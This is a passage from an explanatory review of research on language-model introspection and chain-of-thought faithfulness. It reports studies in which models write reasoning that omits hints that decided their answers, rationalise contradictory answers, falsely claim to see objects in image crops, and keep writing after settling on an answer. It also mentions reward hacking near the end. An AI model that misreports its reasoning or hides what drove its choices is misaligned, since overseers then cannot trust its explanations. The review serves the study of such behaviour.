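Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself. If it has to predict the second letter of the word it would use to complete a sentence about mountain summits, it might work out internally that it would say "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long answers, such as the main character of a story they would write, since a single forward pass can't produce a whole story. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in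 to pressure, for example by changing its answer when someone asks "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

These results partly answer Sarkar, because a model's statement about itself can depend on its own internal processing as well as on what it has read. But if the models are simulating themselves, they have access to their answers but not to the process that produces them. Claude 3.5 Haiku might correctly predict that its answer to 36 + 59 would end in 5 and still describe carrying the 1.

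The comparison with another model is also less informative the more the two models differ. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a model might predict itself better simply because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore tested 21 open models, some of them nearly identical. The closest pairs were versions of the same model trained from different random starting settings.

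Song and colleagues used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured which sentence the model was more likely to produce, then asked the model which was better. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match a nearly identical model's. The researchers found that a model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were more similar, with no additional advantage when the probabilities were the model's own. A second experiment, on predicting words, also gave no evidence of special access.

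The models usually chose the grammatical sentence under both methods, so they did understand the question. But the two methods often gave different results about which sentences were better. Their agreement was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since Binder's models had been trained to predict their own behaviour and Song's had not. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a newer benchmark, suggests that such training isn't always necessary. It reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (how they would respond) without explicit training for it. Their performance didn't transfer easily between tasks, though, and knowing how they would respond is different from knowing the process that produces the response.

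### Reporting the reasons for a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to testing explanations. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. One agent, Macbeth, always chose between condos, for example. For each agent, the researchers gave five attributes of the options random weights between −100 and +100.

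Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, ignoring the other three weights. Condo A has a light score of 0.5 and a ceiling score of 0.9, so its total is 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.9 = 4. Condo B scores 0.4 and 0.2, so its total is 32 − 8 = 24, and Macbeth prefers B. The models were given 50 such choices for each agent, but not the weights.

The researchers then estimated the weights the models were using from thousands of new choices, and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. These conversations contained no earlier choices from which the models could infer the weights. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and about zero, so common sense about which attributes matter can't explain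 the result. But a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

Training the models to report the correct weights for half of the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best figure for people in a comparable task is about 0.80.

The training also helped with choices for new agents, where the models relied on their ordinary preferences. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is more useful if it holds up, because most of the preferences people want to ask about were not deliberately trained into a model. It is also easier to explain away, since common sense could guide both the choices and the reports. Some of the gain may also come from learning how to express a preference as a number.

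Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model on Macbeth's choices may also have made it tend to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly. That would still be a problem for Sarkar's strongest conclusion, because the reports would reflect something real about what drives the model's choices.

An accurate report of the weights gives little evidence about whether the processing was serial, though. A model could consider five attributes one after another or all at once and reach the same total with the same weights. It can therefore correctly report why it chose a condo without describing any step of the choice.

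### Noticing a planted concept

Another approach is to change a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds. On some trials he added a pattern representing a concept to the model's activity, and on others he added nothing. According to Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the models rarely reported a thought when none had been added, and they detected added ones at a rate clearly above zero.

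The words of the prompt don't reveal whether a pattern is present, so a correct report must depend on the model's internal state. Singh and colleagues accept this but think such a report falls short of introspection in a strong sense. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds some threshold could pass the same test without representing anything about the state it reports.

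They also tested whether models detect an intervention specifically or just notice that something is odd. In a new condition, they left the model's activity alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. When the only options were an injected thought or nothing unusual, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections better than chance and rarely raised false alarms on normal trials, but they often labelled the obsession prompts as injections. Even when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, the models couldn't reliably tell injections from obsession prompts.

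This doesn't prove that the models have no access to their own states. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, an obsession prompt changes a model's internal activity too, and a model could detect the change without being able to tell where it came from. They also couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey had used, because it isn't available outside Anthropic. But their result means that a report of an injected thought may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They cite Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who found that models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying the concept.

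Yes-or-no questions have another weakness, because an injection can make a model more likely to say yes to anything. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking where the change was. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences and disturbed its internal activity during one of them. They then asked the model which sentence it was, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They also tried to identify the sentence from the model's internal activity, using a probe.

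The researchers could repeat the test at different stages of training because OLMo's developers publish intermediate versions of the model. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than guessing. By the end of base training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. For a long time, the information was easy to read from the model's activity, but its answers didn't reflect it.

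The final score of 89.6% shows that a model can report a fact about its own processing that isn't in the text. But that score came from the most favourable setting, where the disturbance was four times the size of the model's normal activity and was added at the first layer. When the researchers added a disturbance of the same relative size at a later layer, accuracy fell to 37.7%. The disturbance may also be easy to find, since the probe located the sentence 37.2% of the time even before training, when the model's connections were random. Reporting such an easily read signal doesn't imply a general ability to inspect one's own computation.

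Training can also improve reports of this kind. Rubin and colleagues cite Ely Hahami and others, who trained small models to locate disturbances more accurately. They also cite Tang and colleagues, who found that accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on something merely correlated with the signal, and that training with interventions reduces this reliance.

These replies to Sarkar concern answers, preferences and disturbances, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake was about the order of its steps. To test directly whether a model can report its steps, researchers could make it reach the same answer by different internal routes, perhaps by weakening one path and strengthening another, and then ask it how it got there. Marti's repeated displays allowed a similar comparison in people. If the explanation changed with the route, the model would have some access to its own steps. If the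 model described carrying the 1 every time, its explanation would depend only on the question and the answer.

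## Whether the answer is worked out in the written steps

A model's written reasoning can help produce its answer, but it doesn't have to. The model may reach the answer in the first forward pass and then write pages of reasoning that don't change it.

Researchers can find out when a model settles on an answer in three ways. They can stop it partway through its text and force it to answer. They can train a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity. Or they can give the unfinished text to a second model and ask which answer the first one is heading for. The first two methods test whether the model could already give an answer, while the third tests how much a reader could tell about the answer from the text so far.

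### Cutting the text short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used forced answers on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, asked for an answer, and checked whether it matched the answer the model gave after the full text. The reasoning was usually only about four sentences long. The text changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

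The researchers also added mistakes to the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the share of the population with at least four is 0.3 × 0.24 = 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the answer options, and chose 4.67%. It evidently used the altered line, although the question still gave 24%.

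A model's written reasoning can influence its answers without improving them much. Answers to one set of logic questions depended on the written reasoning more than answers to any other set except algebra, yet writing it raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may rely more on its written reasoning when it can't do the task without it.

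### Reading the answer before the text reveals it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used all three methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two newer models that write much longer reasoning texts. They took multiple-choice questions with four options each from two tests. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

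Their probe combined the model's activity over all the tokens so far and learned which tokens to give most weight. It predicted R1's final MMLU answer 88% of the time, averaged over every point in the text. A simpler probe that read one token at a time was right only 32% of the time, so the answer doesn't seem to be present at every token. The second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was told not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet lean towards an option.

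On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often accurate from the start of the text, long before Gemini could predict the answer from the text. On GPQA, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together as R1 wrote more.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary of the study by the company where most of its authors work, defines performativity as a difference between two accuracies at the same point in the text. One is how often the probe (or a forced answer) gives the model's final answer, and the other is how often the second model does. Suppose researchers test 100 questions and get these results:

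| Share of the text written | Probe correct | Second model correct | Performativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 30 | 50 points |
| 50% | 88 | 70 | 18 points |
| 90% | 96 | 94 | 2 points |

The paper mainly reports a related quantity, the performativity rate, which compares how fast the two accuracies rise. In the table, the probe gains 16 points and the second model gains 64 over 80% of the text, so the rate is roughly (0.64 − 0.16) ÷ 0.8 = 0.6. R1's actual rate was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, with rates of 0.435 and 0.227.

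A rate near zero means that the two accuracies rose together, but the probe could still have been more accurate throughout. The gap also depends on how readily the second model picks an option. Because Gemini had to answer "N/A" until the text favoured an option, it would have fallen behind the probe on any question that R1 could answer immediately, even if R1 was only setting out its reasons in a sensible order.

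One MMLU question asked what people meant by "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change.

Phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" are some evidence that R1 was unsure. They appeared in about 2% of steps in texts where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, compared with 4.5% in the other texts. But they didn't reliably occur near a shift in the probe's confidence, so they are a poor guide to when the model changed its answer.

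Difficulty also depends on the model. When Boppana and colleagues gave the MMLU questions to smaller versions of R1, the probe generally found the answer later. A small model may have to work through a question that a large model can answer from memory.

### What a readable answer leaves open

If the remaining text contributes nothing, stopping early should do no harm. Boppana and colleagues tested this by stopping the model once the probe was 95% confident and taking the probe's answer:

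| Result of stopping early | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved on MMLU | 68% | 61% |
| Tokens saved on GPQA | 33% | 26% |
| MMLU accuracy, relative to the full text | 97% | 95% |
| GPQA accuracy, relative to the full text | 101% | 98% |

So R1 didn't need most of the text it wrote on easy questions to reach most of its answers. But stopping early would lower its score on 100 MMLU questions from, say, 90 to about 87.

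An answer that a probe can read early may still change. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Even when later steps don't change the answer, they may have been a real check that would have changed it if they had revealed a mistake.

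The probe may also be detecting which option the model is about to name, rather than a decision, since the model's internal activity must already contain what it needs to write that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with logic puzzles in which a model considers several candidates. They examined the model's activity just before it first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. For Qwen3.5-4B, a probe trained to predict the next name from this activity was correct 96.6% of the time, while one trained to predict the final answer was correct 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

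But Han and colleagues got the opposite result with another model, Qwen3-8B, on MMLU questions, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. That setting is closer to Boppana's, and the forced answers in *Reasoning Theater* don't depend on a probe. The puzzle result is a good reason to check what a probe is reading, but it probably doesn't explain the early answers on MMLU.

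Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would call an outside tool. In some cases the probe could predict this before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the model's activity towards the other decision, its behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision. Some of the written reasoning therefore followed from a decision already under way.

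Not every decision forms early. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that can act or abstain. Through the first three-quarters of the model's reasoning, a probe predicted its decision no better than was possible from the text alone, scoring between 0.64 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.976 at the end of the reasoning, but by then it may have been picking up what the model had just written.

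### How much a single step matters

A text can contain a few steps that determine the answer and many that don't. To find where the model commits to an answer, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made it answer after every sentence. They kept only texts that made a clear difference, leaving out questions the model could answer correctly without writing. In most of these texts, one sentence moved the model from no firm answer to its final one. For the model gpt-oss-20b on a set of maths problems, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

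This sentence came after 13–23% of the text for Google's Gemma 4 and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. To test whether the later text mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in it, and gpt-oss-20b still gave its original answer 95% of the time. When they altered a fifth of the numbers in the earlier text and removed the later text, the model gave its original answer only 61% of the time.

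They overstate slightly when they call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the process without affecting the result. When they altered half the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, even though the model could still read the intact working that had led to its answer.

Scalena and colleagues also found that the turning point depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the questions, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The way the texts were chosen may explain some of this disagreement, because leaving out questions that a model can answer without writing removes many of the easy ones, where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text.

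Forced answers can mislead too, because they can miss the importance of a plan. Suppose a model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first thinks of 5 × 4 = 20. It then writes that it should convert the number to decimal to check. If researchers make it answer at that point, it may still say 20. If they let it continue, it will get 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and answer 19. The plan led to the right answer, but the forced answer would change only after the calculation, so the calculation would seem to be responsible.

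Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by letting the model finish. They had it continue 100 times from just after a given sentence and 100 times from just before it, and compared the final answers. From the second set, they used only continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. By this measure, sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations, which had seemed to matter most with forced answers. The main experiment covered only 20 texts by one model, all on difficult maths problems.

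*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to test whether a reader can pick out the important steps. It defines a step's importance as the change it makes to the model's chance of reaching its final answer. In a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark made no difference. The second led the model to find a sign error and raised its chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to about 94%, an importance of 0.42.

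The two remarks look equally important in the text. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum the data allowed. Training a model for this task helped considerably with texts that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with those that ended in a right one.

Important steps were rare by this measure, but a step can have an importance of zero and still be necessary. A model that tracks the five cups correctly will write the same next row almost every time, so writing that row barely changes its chance of success. If someone removed the row and didn't let the model write it again, the model might fail. The same problem also affects Du and colleagues' conclusion that better models have effectively solved more problems before they start writing. A high chance of success at the first step may only mean that the model will reliably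 work out the answer as it writes.

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in one reasoning step and measured the effect on the model's confidence in its final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, then averaged the two effects to score the step. If the change lowers confidence from 90% to 88% in the first case and from 50% to 20% in the second, the step's score is (0.02 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.16. The second test matters because the model may be able to get the same information from earlier steps when they are intact.

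On a set of maths problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi K2.6, a very large model, and nearly 60% of those written by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Steps that score low individually could still matter together, so the researchers also removed many at once. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved the accuracy of another model, Nemotron 3 Super, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

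Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the timing of internal and written answers in nine models on seven tests. They counted a model as committed once its internal activity gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, and checked at each step whether that answer had appeared in the text. If the internal answer arrives at step 3 of a ten-step text and the written one at step 7, the two disagree on steps 3 to 6 and agree on the other 60% of steps. Agreement averaged 61.9%.

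Agreement tended to be lower where writing improved accuracy most, which is hard to reconcile with Boppana's result that internal and written answers developed at a similar pace on hard questions. But 30% is a low threshold for treating the model as committed to an answer, and an answer counted as written even if the model had only mentioned it as a possibility. A more direct test in the same study replaced the text of steps during which the internal answer had barely changed. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, so at least those steps seem to have been unnecessary.

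### When written steps make answers worse

Written steps can also lower a model's accuracy, which is evidence that they affect its answers. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for such cases among tasks that people perform worse when they put their thoughts into words. In a well-known experiment from 1990, people who described a face were worse at recognising it afterwards. Words don't capture the small differences between similar faces well.

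Liu, Geng and colleagues gave six models an artificial face and asked them to find the same person among five pictures. All five fitted the same description, which covered features such as hair and eye colour. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Answering directly | Writing steps first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
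| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% |

The last difference isn't statistically significant. The two InternVL2 models did worse than chance because weaker models often replied that all the pictures showed the same person. For the other models, writing about the faces seems to have replaced a good comparison with a worse one.

In another task, the models had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess. One feature gave the right group for eight of the ten, and another identified each vehicle individually, like a licence plate. When GPT-4o answered directly, it learned the whole list in an average of 2.9 rounds. When it wrote steps first, it took 12.5 rounds, often failed to learn the list within the limit of 15, and levelled off at about eight correct out of ten, the score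 it would get by following the general rule and ignoring the exceptions. Writing the steps apparently led it to use a rule, although it could have looked up the right answers in the conversation.

Writing out steps also made most models less accurate at judging whether a string of letters followed the same hidden rules as 15 examples. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4%, where chance was 50%.

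The parallel with people held for only three of the six tasks. On the other three, writing steps often helped models to recognise a logical contradiction and to choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features, but made no significant difference to a task about tilting glasses of water. People do badly on the apartment task partly because they can't remember all the features, but a model can reread them.

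These models are now old, but two later studies suggest that the problem persists in newer ones. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports that extended reasoning helped with questions about what people mean but hurt on some others, such as questions about everyday physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models failed more often on questions about what other people believe when their reasoning was longer. The reasoning itself probably caused some of these failures, since limiting reasoning tokens reduced them, though harder questions might also have led to both longer reasoning and more failures. Neither study repeated the face test.

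### Models that look at a picture in stages

Some models that accept images can now zoom in while they reason. The model writes a few lines, selects part of the picture, receives an enlarged crop, and continues. The crops form a record much like a series of fixations, and each can add detail that the model couldn't make out before. *Q-CueGraph* (2026), which presents a method for choosing the parts of an image to show a model, cites Yarbus on how instructions change where people look.

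In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, use the crops they request by replacing those crops with ones from the wrong part of the picture. Accuracy hardly changed, and sometimes rose slightly. Inserting mistakes into the written reasoning had a much larger effect. The models evidently relied more on their text than on the crops.

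In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the first image crop with one that definitely contained the object in question or one that definitely didn't, then checked whether the model's next lines correctly reported the object as present or absent.

| Model | Claimed to see an absent object | Denied an object that was there |
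|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTWI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes almost always wrote that it could see the object, and CodeV usually wrote that it couldn't, whatever the crop contained. Many of these content reports were false. The first three models zoomed in on more than 94% of questions, but zooming raised their accuracy by at most three percentage points and sometimes lowered it.

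The models could still answer correctly because they also had the full image. A model may recognise the object in its first view and then zoom in without needing to, just as a viewer may recognise a face in one or two fixations and keep looking. The order of the crops would then be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues think training produces this behaviour. If a model can answer a training question without zooming, it gets the same reward whether or not it uses the crop. When they repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on one test, while the rate at which it claimed to see absent objects rose from 51.7% to 100%. They trained their own model, FaithTWI, on questions where the right crop made a difference. It described crops much more accurately and answered 90.1% of questions correctly, against 78.5% for the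 model it was based on. So a model can learn to use its crops, though these results don't show that it uses them in every answer.

Models may also attend less to the image as they write more. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that one model, Kimi-VL, shifted its attention from the image to its own earlier text as it reasoned. Some of that shift may come from the growing amount of text.

### What a driving model writes about the road

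Researchers can compare a driving model's written reasoning with both the scene and the resulting action. In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) tested Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, which takes video from a car's cameras and produces a short explanation and a planned path. They ran the model three times on each of 100 recorded scenes.

The explanations scored 42.5% overall. This score averages how well the things mentioned matched the things nearby (35.3%) and how often the stated action matched the planned path (49.6%). A nearby pedestrian was left out of the explanation in 94 of the 282 runs that could be checked. When the stated action was to stop, the planned path kept going 37.9% of the time.

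The figure for pedestrians is hard to interpret. The researchers searched the explanations for keywords and counted every pedestrian within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side, including some who may not have affected the driving. An explanation can also leave out a pedestrian whom the model did take into account. The mismatch over stopping is easier to interpret because it is between the model's stated action and its own plan. One part of the model writes the explanation and another draws the path, so the design doesn't guarantee that they agree.

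In 88 of the 100 scenes, changing only the random seed changed the explanation. Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera's picture and covered a tenth of it. In 38 of 265 runs, the path changed but the explanation stayed exactly the same. The part that draws the path uses random sampling, so some paths might have changed without the blur. Even so, someone reading only the explanations from those 38 runs couldn't have known that the car would drive differently.

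## What the written steps leave out

Like the driving model's explanations, written steps can leave out something that influenced the answer, even when the steps helped produce it. A model might work through a physics problem line by line, each line depending on the last, after something in the prompt had already made it more likely to choose option C. To find out how often models omit such influences, researchers introduce one themselves, so they know what the steps should mention.

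### Planting a hint

The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases where the model's answer changes to C.
4. Count how many of the texts in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without a hint, and 300 of its answers change to the hinted option when the hint is added. If the texts accompanying 90 of those 300 answers mention the hint, the rate is 30%. The other 700 questions don't count, because the model either didn't follow the hint or had already chosen that option. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the hint presumably caused the 300 changes, yet 210 of the texts contain only other reasons.

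Marti's participants left out almost half of their fixations, but many of their searches might have ended the same way without those fixations. In contrast, a hint that passes step 3 did change the result.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As one cue, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' texts argued for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

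Those models wrote out steps only because the prompt asked them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length, giving them six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

A hint can also change how much the written steps matter. Du and colleagues added a hint to 100 questions. The model switched to the suggested answer on 58 of them, had already chosen it without the hint on 37, and chose a different answer on five. With the hint, far fewer written steps affected the answer, even on the 37 questions where the answer was the same either way. So the model could reach the same answer while depending much less on its written steps.

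### Rates for newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated Chen's experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. Five of the hints were sentences or tags added to the prompt, and they changed 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged that 69.7% of the texts relied on the hint.

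Young also used a looser method, which accepted any text containing telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the rest to a panel of three other models. The table shows the results of both methods for six of the 12 models.

| Model | Texts accepted by the looser method | Texts that relied on the hint, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
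| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 models by the looser method but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge. A model can note that a professor favours answer C, then present C as the result of its own reasoning. The reader then knows that the hint was there but not that it decided the answer.

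DeepSeek-R1 reported what influenced it 39% of the time in Chen's study, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in a study by James Chua and Owain Evans that Barez and colleagues cite. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, Young's judge applied a broader definition, and the model may have changed between the two studies, so none of these figures can be treated as R1's general rate.

The rate also depends on the kind of hint:

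| Hint | Answers it changed | Texts that relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

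The figure in the first row could be low partly because of noise. Young asked each question once per condition, and an answer might have changed to the hinted option even without the hint. Suppose this happened in 2% of the 5,976 runs with that hint, or about 120 times. There would have been no influence to report in those runs, and leaving them out would raise the rate from 35.5% to about 44%, still the lowest in the table.

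The models were most likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking rules. This is useful to anyone checking the text for cheating, although Young's last hint also told the model to use the information, which may have prompted the model to mention it. Young cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones on logic puzzles.

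A simple keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. But the prompt asked the models only to choose one option, so they may have left the hint out of a short answer simply because the question didn't call for it.

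How long a model reasons can also affect what its written steps leave out. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-OSS-120B was given cues about a preferred answer at three levels of reasoning effort. In one condition, the share of cue-following answers whose text recorded a commitment to the cue rose with effort, from 15% to 60% to 82%. The model followed the cue about equally often at every level, so answers that followed it silently became less common as effort increased.

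More effort therefore made the text more informative without making the model less suggestible, though a longer text also gives a judge more places to find a mention of the hint. Across models, length does not reliably predict openness about the hint. Chen and colleagues found that texts that omitted the hint tended to be longer, and Young found no consistent relationship between the typical length of a model's text and the model's openness.

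### Opposite questions, same answer

Few users tell a chatbot that they have gained unauthorized access to the answer key. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for omissions without planting hints. They asked models to compare two things and then reversed the question.

Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no 198 times out of 200 when asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In one response it argued that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of a place in the southern hemisphere. By the same argument, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered no 126 times out of 200. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

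The order of the names made a difference, but neither text mentions this. Arcuschin and colleagues think models lean towards yes or no on certain kinds of question and then write an argument that fits. In other pairs, the model instead changed its facts, giving the same film two different release dates to keep its answer the same.

The study tested 4,834 pairs of questions on 15 leading models and one that had only been through pretraining, with ten answers to each question. To count as unfaithful, a pair had to meet three conditions. First, the model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. For example, a model meets this condition if it says no all ten times when no is right, and six times out of ten on the reversed question, where yes is right, because its accuracy is 100% on one and 40% on the other. Second, the model had to lean the same way on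 similar questions, for example by saying no 56% of the time when half the right answers were yes. Third, the question it did worse on had to be the one whose right answer went against that lean.

The rate was highest for GPT-4o mini, at 13.49% of pairs, compared with 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length before answering, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, its rate fell to 0.04%, or two pairs. Raising the limit to 64,000 tokens increased the rate slightly, because the model then invented reasons to answer yes or no to some questions it had previously declined to answer.

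DeepSeek-R1's 0.37% is much lower than the quarter of texts in Young's study that did not acknowledge relying on the hint, mostly because the studies use different denominators. Hint tests include only answers that a planted influence changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all their pairs, whether or not anything biased the model. Young's five text hints gave about 29,900 runs, and the influence went unreported in 3,115 of them, which is about 30% of the changed answers but about 10% of the runs.

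The remaining gap isn't surprising, because a professor's opinion influences a model more than the order of two names does, and the three conditions exclude weak leanings. Reversing a question also reveals an omission only if the omission leads the model to contradict itself. A model that has learned which of two films came out first will answer both versions correctly and pass the test, even if its written argument had nothing to do with the answer. A rate of 0.04% therefore doesn't mean that the other 99.96% of pairs had faithful explanations.

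Some of the contradictions may not be rationalisations, because reversing a question could change which facts a model recalls, and the model might then reason honestly from different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this possibility but note that the changes of fact tend to support the same answer. They also found that a probe could partly detect the model's leaning towards an answer before the reasoning began, much as Boppana's probe could detect early answers on easy questions.

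Another omission occurred in hard maths problems. A model sometimes reached the right conclusion through a step that didn't follow, and wrote it up as if it were a proof. When shown the step in a separate run, the same model classified it as illogical. The text evidently left out how the model had found the answer, which it might have guessed or remembered.

### When training penalises the text

Training can unintentionally make a text less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was also applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task, for example by writing a program that prints the results its tests expect.

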